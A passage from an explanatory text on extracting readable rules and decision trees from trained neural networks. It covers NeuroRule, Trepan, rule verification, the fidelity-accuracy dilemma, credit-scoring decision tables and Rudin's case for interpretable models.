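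2. **Prune it.** The program removes connections with small weights and retrains, for as long as the network remains accurate enough. The telephone and Monday drop out here. Suppose that the remaining weights settle at 4.
3. **Cluster the hidden activations.** The program records each hidden unit's value for every training case and merges values that lie close together. The lender's hidden unit takes the values 0.002, 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998, which merge into roughly 0.06 and 0.94. If the network classifies too many cases wrongly with the merged values, the program tries finer clusters.
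4. **Write rules from the hidden units to the output.** A hidden value of 0.94 gives a probability of a bad loan of about 0.97, and a value of 0.06 gives about 0.03. The rules are therefore "if h is 0.94, bad loan" and "if h is 0.06, good loan".
5. **Write rules from the inputs to the hidden units.** The hidden value is 0.94 if savings are low and the applicant owns no property, and likewise for the other two pairs of adverse facts.
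6. **Merge the two sets of rules.** Substituting the conditions from step 5 into the rules from step 4 removes the hidden unit. One of the results is "if savings are low and the applicant owns no property, bad loan".

NeuroRule's main advance was the clustering in step 3, which allowed a hidden unit to have three or four typical values instead of just on or off, with rules that accounted for each value. However, the number of combinations grows quickly as units are added. Three hidden units with three values each have 27 combinations, which a program can easily list, but 15 such units have more than 14 million. Pruning was therefore essential, and as a result the rules described the pruned network, not the one the developer had first trained. A lender that wants the rules to explain its actual decisions has to make those decisions with the pruned network. Bart Baesens and colleagues later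 tried NeuroRule on real loan data.

According to Duch, a method Setiono published in 2000 combines these ideas. It uses a penalty to prune a network and then extracts M-of-N rules, but it works only with yes/no inputs.

### What has to be true of the network

Decompositional methods work only if each hidden unit has a few typical values. For SUBSET and MofN there should be two, near 0 and near 1. The lender's hidden unit is close enough, since treating 0.119 as off and 0.881 as on changes no classification. But an output unit in another network could have a weight of 8 from each of two hidden units and a bias of −6. If both hidden units have a value of 0.4, the total is 0.4 and the network predicts a bad loan with a probability of 0.6. A method that treats both units as off gets a total of −6 and predicts a good loan. Towell and Shavlik regarded the assumption as mild because a developer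 can make the sigmoid steeper, though this again means adapting the network to suit the explanation.

Small weights cause another kind of error. Suppose a unit with a bias of −6 has one input with a weight of 4 and 20 more with weights of 0.15. No single small weight matters, but together they can raise the total from 4 to 7, past the threshold of 6. Towell and Shavlik explain that such accumulated effects can make extracted rules err in both directions, and that only an exact copy of each unit and its connections would rule this out. Such a copy would be as hard to read as the network.

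The methods also suit small networks best. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and found that most of the methods suited shallow networks. Publications surged in the 1990s and then fell, perhaps because interest in neural networks declined.

### Why no shortcut is likely

A better search method probably can't remove these limits in every case. According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. A method that quickly solved every case of an NP-hard problem could also be used to quickly solve many other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. Golea also found that learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard, so a developer can't avoid the difficulty by doing without the network.

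Nearly 30 years later, in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied the problem of checking whether extracted rules are true of the network. He proved that this problem is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that one counterexample is enough to disprove a false rule, but there is probably no fast general way to confirm a true one. His proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no combination does. A fast method for checking all such rules would therefore also solve satisfiability, one of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

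Most of Wurm's results concern networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such networks are common today but differ from the sigmoid networks of the 1990s. He also proved the result for networks made entirely of on/off units with weights of −1, 0 or 1, which is close to how SUBSET treats a network, so assuming that units are on or off does not make checking easy. The 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues had already cited a work called *Extracting provably correct rules from artificial neural networks*, although Wurm believed that nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before.

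Wurm also proved that, however much computing time is available, a finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules can completely fix the output of a ReLU network only if that output is the same for every input. Each rule only confines the output to some range over some region of inputs, so wherever the output varies smoothly within a region, someone could build a slightly different network that obeys all the same rules. This limit matters less for the researchers of the 1990s, because they mostly wanted to explain classifications. A finite set of rules can specify exactly which applicants a network refuses, even though it generally can't reproduce a probability that varies continuously with income.

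These results describe the worst case, and many networks are much easier. The lender could check "at least 2 of 3" by running all eight possible applications through its network. With 20 yes/no inputs, a computer could still run all of the roughly one million combinations. With 69 inputs, or with inputs such as income that can take countless values, the lender would have to test the rules on a sample of cases and accept that they might fail on others.

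## Rules learned by putting questions to the network

Running cases through a network can be used to find rules as well as to check them. Craven and Shavlik treated explaining a network as a second learning problem, in which a program learns the network's behaviour and expresses it as a decision tree. The correct label for a case is the class the network gives it, even if the network is wrong.

A program that learns rules by questioning a network can get a label for any case it makes up, which learning programs rarely can. A lender can find out almost instantly how its network would classify an invented applicant, but not whether that applicant would have repaid a loan. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle, a term from learning theory for a source that labels any case on request. The program can therefore generate as many labelled cases as it needs and choose ones that bear on the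 part of the decision tree it is working on.

Trepan is named after a surgeon's tool for opening skulls, and also stands for "trees parroting networks". Trepan uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers, the type of unit and the training procedure make no difference. Craven also applied it to ensembles of 20 networks.

### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan first replaces the true classes of the training cases with the classes the network predicts. For example, if a lender's network predicts a bad loan for an applicant with low savings and no property, Trepan labels the case a bad loan even if the applicant repaid.

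The tree starts as a single leaf. Most tree programs then work down one branch at a time, but Trepan always splits the leaf where a split could most increase fidelity. It scores each leaf n as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and has a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but has a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so Trepan splits it first.

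Ordinary programs run short of data further down the tree, because every split divides the cases again. Trepan avoids this by generating new cases and running them through the network. In the 1996 experiments it needed at least 1,000 cases to choose a split, so if only 30 training cases had reached a leaf, it generated 970 more. Each generated case has to satisfy the tests on the path to the leaf. Within those limits, Trepan draws each input's value at random, according to how common the value is in the training data. For a quantity such as income, it draws from a smoothed distribution of the training values.

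To choose the split, Trepan finds the best single test using a measure like C4.5's, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N test. It adds one condition at a time, either leaving M the same or raising it by one, and keeps the change if the measure improves.

For example, the lender's original network has three yes-or-no inputs, so there are eight possible applications, which we assume are equally common. The network refuses the four with at least two adverse facts. The best single test, say low savings, has an information gain of only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect, because the network refuses three of the four applications with low savings and one of the four without. Adding "owns no property" produces two candidates, "at least 1 of 2" and "2 of 2", each with a gain of 0.31. Adding the long loan to either one can produce "at least 2 of 3", which separates the classes completely. Trepan needs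 only this one test, while a tree that tests one fact at a time needs five.

The applications with one or two adverse facts are the most informative. The three with one show that no single fact is enough, and the three with two show that any pair is enough. Suppose none of the lender's past customers had a long loan and no property but healthy savings. A tree grown only from their records would have no example of how the network treats such applicants, whereas Trepan could generate one and query the network.

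Trepan stops splitting a leaf when it is confident that nearly all cases there belong to one class. It keeps inventing cases until the network puts one in a different class or until enough have come out the same. Craven gives the number needed as

z²(1 − ε)/ε

where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the confidence required. For 95% confidence and a tolerance of 5%, z is 1.645 and Trepan needs 52 cases. The user can also limit the size of the tree. Because Trepan makes the most useful splits first, a user who stops early should still get a reasonable summary.

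### The 1996 experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four problems: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and identifying Congress members' parties from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, of up to 40 units, and Trepan's trees were limited to 15 tests. Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity only on cases held out from training.

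| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in Trepan tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

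(C4.5's 74.6% on heart disease, quoted earlier, comes from separate runs in Craven's thesis.)

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although Trepan learned from the classes the network predicted and C4.5 from the true ones. The differences were statistically significant except on promoters. The M-of-N tests can't fully explain Trepan's advantage, because a program called ID2-of-3, which also uses them but learns directly from the data, reached only 74.6% on heart disease. The network had apparently learned regularities that the other programs missed, and Trepan's trees kept much of what it had learned.

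The trees were less impressive as explanations on promoters. Their fidelity was 85.7%, so they disagreed with the network in one case in seven. Anyone using a tree to find out why the network had classified a particular piece of DNA as a promoter would first have to check that the tree classified it the same way.

The sizes also make Trepan's trees look simpler than they are, since one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. If each condition counts separately, the protein-coding trees still shrink from 155 to 36, but the promoter trees grow from 11.2 to 23.8. Craven later allowed up to 31 tests and used 10,000 cases for each split. Fidelity on promoters rose to 89.1%, but the trees averaged 105.5 conditions, compared with 7 for C4.5. One of the protein-coding trees he prints has only two tests, but few people could keep the second in their heads, since it checks whether at least 14 of 28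 conditions hold.

His printed tree for heart disease is easier to use. It first classifies a patient as healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold, including being female, having no chest pain from exercise and having high fasting blood sugar. A doctor would probably question the last condition, but would have to run more cases through the network to find out whether it came from the network or from Trepan's approximation of it.

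Craven also tried Trepan on two networks that other researchers had built without planning to extract rules from them. One decided whether a lift in a simulated ten-storey building should stop or continue. A tree with four tests made the same choice about 90% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements came when the network rated the two actions almost equally. For the exchange-rate network, a tree with five tests agreed on only about 80% of days but predicted the direction of the rate almost as well as the network did (60.6% against 61.6%). Craven thought these disagreements were also mostly close calls. Such errors hardly matter for a lift, but they matter more for a lender because applicants who narrowly miss a loan have good reason to ask why.

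### Invented applicants who could not exist

Because Trepan draws each input's value separately, it can produce impossible combinations. If 5% of applicants are under 20 and 10% have worked for the same employer for twenty years, about one invented applicant in 200 will meet both conditions. The network was never trained on such applicants, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary. A tree that describes this output accurately wastes tests on cases that never occur.

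Craven knew about the problem and partly corrected for it. Where the training cases at a point in the tree differ significantly from those higher up, Trepan estimates how common each value is from the local cases alone. If the tree has separated out the applicants under 20, for example, few or none of the training cases there will have twenty years with one employer, so few or none of the invented cases will either. But on his six classification problems, this correction made almost no difference to fidelity.

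Other comparisons on the same problems show when invented cases help. Without them, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, promoters and stress in English words, and about the same on protein coding and voting. On the sixth problem, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the trees were considerably more faithful without invented cases. Craven's explanation was that many of the telephone measurements depend on one another, so drawing their values separately gave a misleading picture. When he ignored the training data and made every value equally likely, fidelity fell on three problems, most of all on the telephone data.

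One remedy he proposed was to model how the inputs depend on one another. Where possible, it is simpler to use real cases whose true class is unknown. Biologists have plenty of unclassified DNA sequences, and lenders have applications from people whose loans are still running. These work just as well as cases with known outcomes because the network supplies the labels.

Whether unlikely cases should count depends on what the explanation is for. Craven wanted trees to be most faithful to the network where real cases are common, but he accepted that drawing cases uniformly would be reasonable for someone who wanted the description to be equally good everywhere.

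### Proving a rule instead of sampling

Trepan might miss an exception to a rule, however many cases it tries. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) offered a way to prove that a rule has no exceptions. The method, validity interval analysis, assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction.

One rule to test is that the lender's network predicts a bad loan whenever savings are low and the applicant owns no property. An exception would be an applicant who meets both conditions but for whom the network's output is 0.5 or less. Working backwards from that output, we find that 8h − 4 must be zero or less, so h is at most 0.5 and the total into the hidden unit is at most 0. Working forwards from the two conditions, we get 8 from the known facts, minus 6 for the bias, plus between 0 and 4 for the length of the loan. The total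 is therefore between 2 and 6. It can't also be at most 0, so there is no exception.

Thrun's program does the same in larger networks. It gives each unit an interval of possible values and narrows the intervals by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. It can find rules by starting from a single case and gradually widening the conditions for as long as it can still prove the rule.

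Thrun tried this on a network that modelled a robot arm, to find out which joint angles were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. One rule, with limits on two of the five joints, covered 17.1% of all configurations. On average, 11 rules covered more than half of them, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe had to be very narrow. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that accurate, compact rules exist for every network.

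The method is also over-cautious because it treats each layer of weights separately, so it sometimes fails to find a contradiction when the rule is true. This is unsurprising given Wurm's later proof. Thrun tried to verify extracted rules before Wurm, who believed he was the first to do so.

The interval idea lasted longer as a way to check networks than as a way to explain them. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes interval analysis as a popular way to verify that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. It also proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true statement about the network's behaviour around those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Researchers still use the method. For instance, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies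 it to networks that process long sequences.

### The same idea in 2025 and 2026

Building a readable model from a network's answers is now a standard technique, and researchers call the result a surrogate model. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed 132 methods for extracting readable knowledge from neural networks and similar models. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) turns a network that selects which measurements to take next into small trees, one for each measurement period, that experts can follow by hand. *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a separate fidelity to each leaf, an estimate of how likely the original model is to give the same answer there. This would help users of Trepan's promoter trees see which leaves to distrust.

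Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, deal with classes of very unequal size. If a lender has 900 good loans and 100 bad ones, a small tree can match the network's output most of the time by classifying every loan as good. CORTEX therefore gives more weight to mistakes on rare classes, in this example 10 for each misclassified bad loan and about 1.1 for each misclassified good one. Kopanja and colleagues tested it on networks with one or two hidden layers, using eight public data sets of 1,000 to 8,124 cases. For the two-layer network on a credit data set, it produced about 12 rules with four or five conditions each, which matched the network's output in 87.5% of cases.

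This figure probably overstates how well the rules would do on new applicants. CORTEX does not generate new cases, and Kopanja and colleagues grew the trees from the test cases, relabelled by the network. They seem to have measured fidelity on the same cases, because an ordinary decision tree scored 100% on every data set. They also report that Trepan produced roughly 1,500 rules on each of eight very different data sets. That looks like a software fault, so the comparison is poor evidence that CORTEX is better than Trepan.

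*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) shares its name with the 1996 method but works entirely from the network's outputs. The program starts with a population of 100 rule sets. Over 200 generations it recombines and alters them, favouring those that agree most often with the network. The networks had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and classified patients in data sets on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes.

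Rule sets selected only for agreement were far too long to read. When the program also favoured shorter rule sets, the average number of conditions on one version of the heart data fell from 132 to 7, while accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The network scored 88.8%.

Kodavanti and colleagues also tried working without the training data, as an outside auditor might have to, by drawing random values from each input's range. Accuracy on the same heart data dropped to 83.5%. They suggest that the network behaves badly where it had few training cases and that the rules reproduced this behaviour. Craven had much the same trouble with uniform draws thirty years earlier.

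They trained the network without the patients who had extreme measurements. On one version of the breast cancer data, the network was right about 75.9% of these patients, while the short rule sets were right about 92.5%. A doctor who wants a good diagnosis should therefore prefer the rules. But this difference means that the rules disagree with the network about at least 16% of these patients, and the rules cannot explain the network's decisions in those cases.

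## When an explanation must choose between matching the network and being right

The evolved rule sets for breast cancer classify cases better than the network they describe. Researchers had been getting such results since the early 1990s and mostly took them as good news. In 2004 Zhou pointed out that researchers were scoring their rules on both fidelity to the network and accuracy, which cannot always improve together.

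### Two scores that come apart

Researchers at the time mostly judged extracted rules by the four criteria of the 1995 survey: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou wrote fidelity and accuracy as formulas. Let h(x) be the true class of a case x, N(x) the network's answer and R(x) the answer the rules give. Over a set of test cases,

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

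Zhou's paper has no formulas for consistency or comprehensibility.

When the network misclassifies a test case, the rules lose accuracy if they repeat the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the true class. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It follows from the definitions of fidelity and accuracy, so no better extraction method can remove it.

The definitions also limit the scores. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 cases and the rules are right on 94. The rules must have corrected at least four of the network's errors, and each correction is a disagreement, so fidelity is at most 96%. It may well be lower. If the rules corrected seven errors and introduced three, they would still be right on 94 cases, but fidelity would be 90%. The minimum is 84%, reached if the network's ten errors and the rules' six all fall on different cases.

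With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever the rules and the network disagree, so we can work out from published figures how often each was right. Craven and Shavlik's trees for heart disease disagreed with the network on 5.9% of patients and were 2.7 points less accurate, so the network alone was right on roughly 4.3% of patients and the tree alone on about 1.6%. On the promoter data, where fidelity was only 85.7%, the trees were right in about two-fifths of the disagreements, although the fidelity score counts every disagreement as a failure. The trees corrected more than half of the network's errors but made a larger number of new ones.

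Zhou cites six works in which extracted rules classified new cases better than the network they came from. One is by Towell and Shavlik, who rated MofN's rules "equal or superior to the networks" in a conference paper. That is slightly more favourable than the results in their longer 1993 paper. Extracted rules may do better because a short list of them can't reproduce all the peculiarities that a network picks up from its training cases. Pushing such rules towards 100% fidelity would then lower their accuracy towards the network's.

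### Zhou's two goals

A year earlier, Zhou and two colleagues had published a method that extracted rules from groups of networks. One setting gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another did the reverse. They had not said which setting a user should prefer.

Zhou argued that the choice between fidelity to the network and accuracy depends on what the rules are for, and that the field had confused two purposes. Someone who wants a classifier that is both accurate and readable may train a network only as a step towards it. Zhou called this rule extraction *using* neural networks, and he would judge the rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, ignoring fidelity. Someone else may want to know how a particular trained network works, which he called rule extraction *for* neural networks. Here he would replace accuracy with fidelity and keep the other two criteria. Rules that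 are more accurate than the network are even undesirable for this purpose, because they do not describe what the network does.

Zhou considered producing a readable classifier the main goal and understanding the network a secondary one. He reasoned that people tolerate a network only because it predicts better than the alternatives on some problems, so they want its accuracy. He therefore criticised studies that presented 100% fidelity as an achievement in itself.

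The distinction seems right, but Zhou should probably have applied it to consistency too. Breiman's 100 training runs gave 32 distinct networks. If two such networks disagree on five cases in 100, perfectly faithful rules for each must disagree on the same five. Requiring the rules to agree across training runs would penalise them for being faithful. That requirement is reasonable for a readable classifier, whose owner doesn't want its answers to depend on random starting weights. For explaining one network, consistency makes sense only if it means that rules extracted repeatedly from that same network agree. The later *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* doesn't make clear whether "different training sessions" means retraining the network or rerunning the extraction program on the same one.

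### What a refused applicant needs

The invented lender's network refuses anyone with at least two of the three adverse facts. If applicants with healthy savings mostly repay, even when the loan is long and they own no property, an extraction program that detected this might produce the rule "refuse if savings are low and at least one other adverse fact holds". This rule is more accurate than the network, but it is useless to an applicant with healthy savings, a long loan and no property whom the network has refused, because the rule would approve the loan.

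So the refused applicant needs an explanation that matches the network, as long as the network makes the decisions. If the lender replaced the network with the rule, which would have approved this applicant, the rule would correctly explain every later refusal and nobody would need to measure its fidelity.

A safety assessor needs fidelity for a different reason: to find the network's errors before they hurt someone. Rules that correct those errors hide them from the assessor. Average fidelity is also a poor measure for this purpose, because rules could match a network on 99% of cases and differ on the 1% that are dangerous.

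Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, raise the same complaint about averages, and still distinguish between extracted models that make the predictions and those that only explain them. To address the complaint, they attach an estimate of fidelity to every leaf of the extracted tree. They hold back a third of the training cases to check how often the tree and the network agree. For each new case, they calculate the probability of one of the two classes twice, once assuming the network chose that class and once assuming it chose the other. The two results form an interval, and a wide interval means the estimate is uncertain.

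They tried this on a network with five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters, which predicted from ten chemical properties whether a molecule would block a certain liver enzyme. The network classified 76.4% of the 12,665 molecules correctly and the tree 71.8%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 4.6%. A chemist could see which leaves were likely to contain disagreements and trust the tree only in the others. This helps the assessor more than the applicant, since a lender considering a particular applicant can run both models and see whether they agree.

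### Six rules for a Benelux lender

*Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) tested rule extraction on real loans. It compared NeuroRule, Trepan and Nefclass, which learns fuzzy rules, with C4.5 and logistic regression on three data sets. One was the public German credit data, with 1,000 applicants, and the other two came from lenders. One of the lenders' sets, Bene 1, came from a major financial institution in the Benelux countries and contained 3,123 applicants, with 33 facts about each.

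On Bene 1, the pruned network was 71.85% accurate. The models that NeuroRule and Trepan extracted from it had the same accuracy and 100% fidelity. NeuroRule needed six rules, while C4.5rules, the version of C4.5 that produces rules instead of a tree, needed 17. In Zhou's terms, 100% fidelity is a complete success at explaining the network. It also means that the extracted models repeated all of the network's mistakes, which affected more than a quarter of the applicants.

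Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, print the rules. One of them reads, in slightly plainer words:

> If the loan runs over 12 months and its purpose is to provide cash, and the applicant has savings of at most €12.40 and has been a client for three years or less, then the applicant is bad.

Four more rules describe other bad applicants, and the sixth is the default that everyone else is good.

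### The same rules as a table

Baesens and colleagues thought a list of rules was still an inconvenient thing to use, and turned it into a decision table. Such a table lists every combination of conditions that matters, together with the decision for each. The original has one column per combination. Here each combination is a row, and a dash means that the condition makes no difference:

| | Savings | Economic sector | Purpose | Term | Years as client | Owns property | Income | Applicant |
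|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≤ €12.40 | C | – | – | – | – | – | bad |
| 2 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 months | ≤ 3 | yes | – | good |
| 3 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 months | ≤ 3 | no | ≤ €719 | good |
| 4 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 months | ≤ 3 | no | > €719 | bad |
| 5 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 months | > 3 | – | – | good |
| 6 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | > 12 months | ≤ 3 | – | – | bad |
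| 7 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | > 12 months | > 3 | yes | – | good |
| 8 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | > 12 months | > 3 | no | – | bad |
| 9 | ≤ €12.40 | other | second-hand car | – | ≤ 3 | yes | – | good |
| 10 | ≤ €12.40 | other | second-hand car | – | ≤ 3 | no | ≤ €719 | good |
| 11 | ≤ €12.40 | other | second-hand car | – | ≤ 3 | no | > €719 | bad |
| 12 | ≤ €12.40 | other | second-hand car | – | > 3 | – | – | good |
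| 13 | ≤ €12.40 | other | other | – | – | – | – | good |
| 14 | > €12.40 | – | – | – | – | – | – | good |

The full table for Bene 1 had 192 combinations. A program shrinks a table by merging neighbouring combinations that lead to the same decision, and by trying different orders for the questions. In a small example from Mues and colleagues, a lender accepts anyone with high savings, as well as property owners who have been clients for more than three years. These three yes/no questions give eight combinations. Merging neighbours leaves five if property is the first question, but four if savings is first. The same method reduced the German credit table from 6,600 combinations to 11.

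Each applicant fits exactly one combination, so an expert can check that the table has no gaps and never gives two answers. The table is also quick to use. A loan officer needs four of the seven facts to accept an applicant who fits combination 12. With the list of rules, the officer would have to find a failed condition in each of the five rules before applying the default.

Combinations 2 to 5 and 9 to 12 involve the same tests and lead to the same results. Mues and colleagues therefore also drew the rules as a decision diagram, a tree whose branches can rejoin, so that the shared part appears only once. This cut the number of tests for Bene 1 from 12 to 9 but did not reduce the number for German credit.

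### An easy network to explain

Rule extraction succeeded on Bene 1 largely because the network was so simple. Pruning had left it with one hidden unit and eight yes/no inputs, so its decision depended only on whether one weighted sum passed a threshold. A logistic regression on the same eight inputs can reproduce any decision rule of this kind. The lender could therefore have made the same decisions with a fixed weight for each input, much like an ordinary scorecard. Pruning was still useful because it found eight inputs that were enough. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether rule extraction can explain a network that needs its hidden units.

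Nor can the rules match the network everywhere, despite the fidelity of 100%. They use exactly eight yes/no conditions, one for each input. Consider four applicants who all have savings below €12.40, work outside sector C and became clients in the last three years:

| Applicant | Purpose | Owns property | Term over 12 months | Income over €719 | Rules' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash | yes | yes | no | bad |
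| B | cash | yes | no | yes | good |
| C | second-hand car | no | yes | no | good |
| D | second-hand car | no | no | yes | bad |

A and B differ only in term and income, and the rules reject A but not B. For a weighted sum to do the same, a long term must count against an applicant more than a high income counts in their favor. C and D differ in the same two facts, but the rules reject D and not C, which requires the high income to count for more. No set of weights can meet both requirements, so the network must disagree with the rules about at least one of these four kinds of applicant. Since measured fidelity was 100%, that kind cannot have been in the sample. The disagreement may concern very few people, but 100% fidelity on a sample does not prove that the rules always match the network's decisions, even for a network this simple.

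A loan officer would surely also question two pairs of combinations in the table. Combinations 3 and 4 differ only in income, as do 10 and 11, and in each pair the applicant with the *higher* income is classed as bad. Perhaps people with very low incomes got these loans only if the lender knew something else in their favour, or perhaps the pattern is an accident of the data. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but a reader can see the pattern and question it, which would be impossible from the 71.85% accuracy figure alone.

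### What counting rules leaves out

Counting rules is easy and objective, which explains why nearly everyone did it. But in the 2003 study, Baesens and colleagues found Trepan's trees hard to read despite their small size, because they were full of M-of-N tests. Craven's protein-coding tree, with its test for 14 of 28 conditions, has the same fault. Counting conditions as well as tests would catch these examples, but it would rate "at least 2 of 3" as no harder to read than "all 3", which few people would accept.

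The case for decision tables rested at first on counts of this kind and on general research about diagrams. Members of the same group later tested users in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011). They asked participants to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and say whether two models were equivalent. They measured speed, accuracy and confidence, and decision tables did best. According to a later paper by Piltaver and colleagues, all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. The result shows that beginners can learn to use a table quickly, but it is weaker evidence about a loan officer who has worked with scorecards for ten years.

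Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 98 questions about decision trees to 69 people, including experts in data mining. The trees had three to 11 leaves. How far down the tree someone had to go to answer a question mattered most, though researchers had usually ignored it. A large tree can be easy to use if most cases reach a leaf near the top. Depth is a sensible measure for a refused applicant, who is concerned with only one path through the tree, but an auditor who has to check the whole model still has reason to care about its total size. Piltaver and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 50 students in which people tended to understand larger models less well, so size is still a useful, if crude, measure.

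### Why keep the network?

There is little reason to keep using a network if readable rules extracted from it are more accurate, or if they are equally accurate and match it on every case, as on Bene 1. The network is worth keeping only when it predicts better than any readable model, and then any readable model of the whole network must disagree with it on some cases. Zhou's paper comes close to this conclusion but does not draw it.

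In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that are readable from the start. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, then a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of them.

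Rudin's argument does not apply to all explanations. One of Thrun's rules for the robot arm covered only 17.1% of configurations, but he had proved that it held for every configuration it covered. The rule correctly explained part of the network, though it could not have replaced the whole. Rudin's argument does work against readable models meant to describe everything a network does, which most of the extraction methods produced.

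Rudin's more damaging objection to fidelity as a measure is that it compares only answers, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the American data she has studied. A model that explained such a program by race might agree with it nearly always, but prisoners would be told they were high-risk because they were black, even though the program never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. A rule that agrees with the network about a refused applicant's case may therefore still give the wrong reason for the refusal.

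Rudin argues that choosing a readable model often doesn't reduce accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts rather than, say, pixels. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models to find and fix mistakes in the data brought larger gains. She also compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts, with three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. The long COMPAS questionnaire is also a drawback because, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain an error.

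This comparison is less relevant to neural networks than it looks. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says people could probably read it if its owner published it. Her case against networks rests more on the general experience that simple and complex models often perform equally well, which the medical comparisons and Hoadley's scorecard also support.

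CORELS matters here for another reason. Researchers in the 1990s usually showed that extraction was worthwhile by beating C4.5, but C4.5 chooses one test at a time and never reconsiders. Rudin says that such programs may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS instead looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy a user would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is very hard in the worst case, but for the Broward County data CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute. A program like this might have found six good rules for Bene 1 directly. If so, NeuroRule's advantage over C4.5rules came partly from a weak opponent.

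Johansson and colleagues still find networks useful for building decision trees. They report that trees extracted from networks often do better than trees that C4.5 and similar programs grow from the data, and suggest that a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in its examples. Rudin would probably not object, since she accepts black boxes as a step in an investigation and opposes them only as the final product. Zhou's main goal is also to use the network to build another model and then discard the network.

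Rudin considers a legal rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the stronger proposal stricter by requiring the company to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. This would be hard to prove. CORELS can show that no better list of rules exists within the kind it searches, but a company would also have to rule out every other readable form, including those not yet invented. The milder version would require only an experiment, and Baesens and colleagues had already done one of that kind when they compared their networks with C4.5 and logistic regression.

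## Measuring how much each input matters across a data set

A list of rules or a decision table suits a lender, who has to accept or refuse each applicant. Ecologists and hydrologists more often used networks to predict a quantity, such as the density of trout nests in a stream or the flow of a river, and rules describe quantities less well. They also wanted to know which of their measured variables mattered most. A regression gave them one coefficient for each variable, and they wanted something similar for a network.

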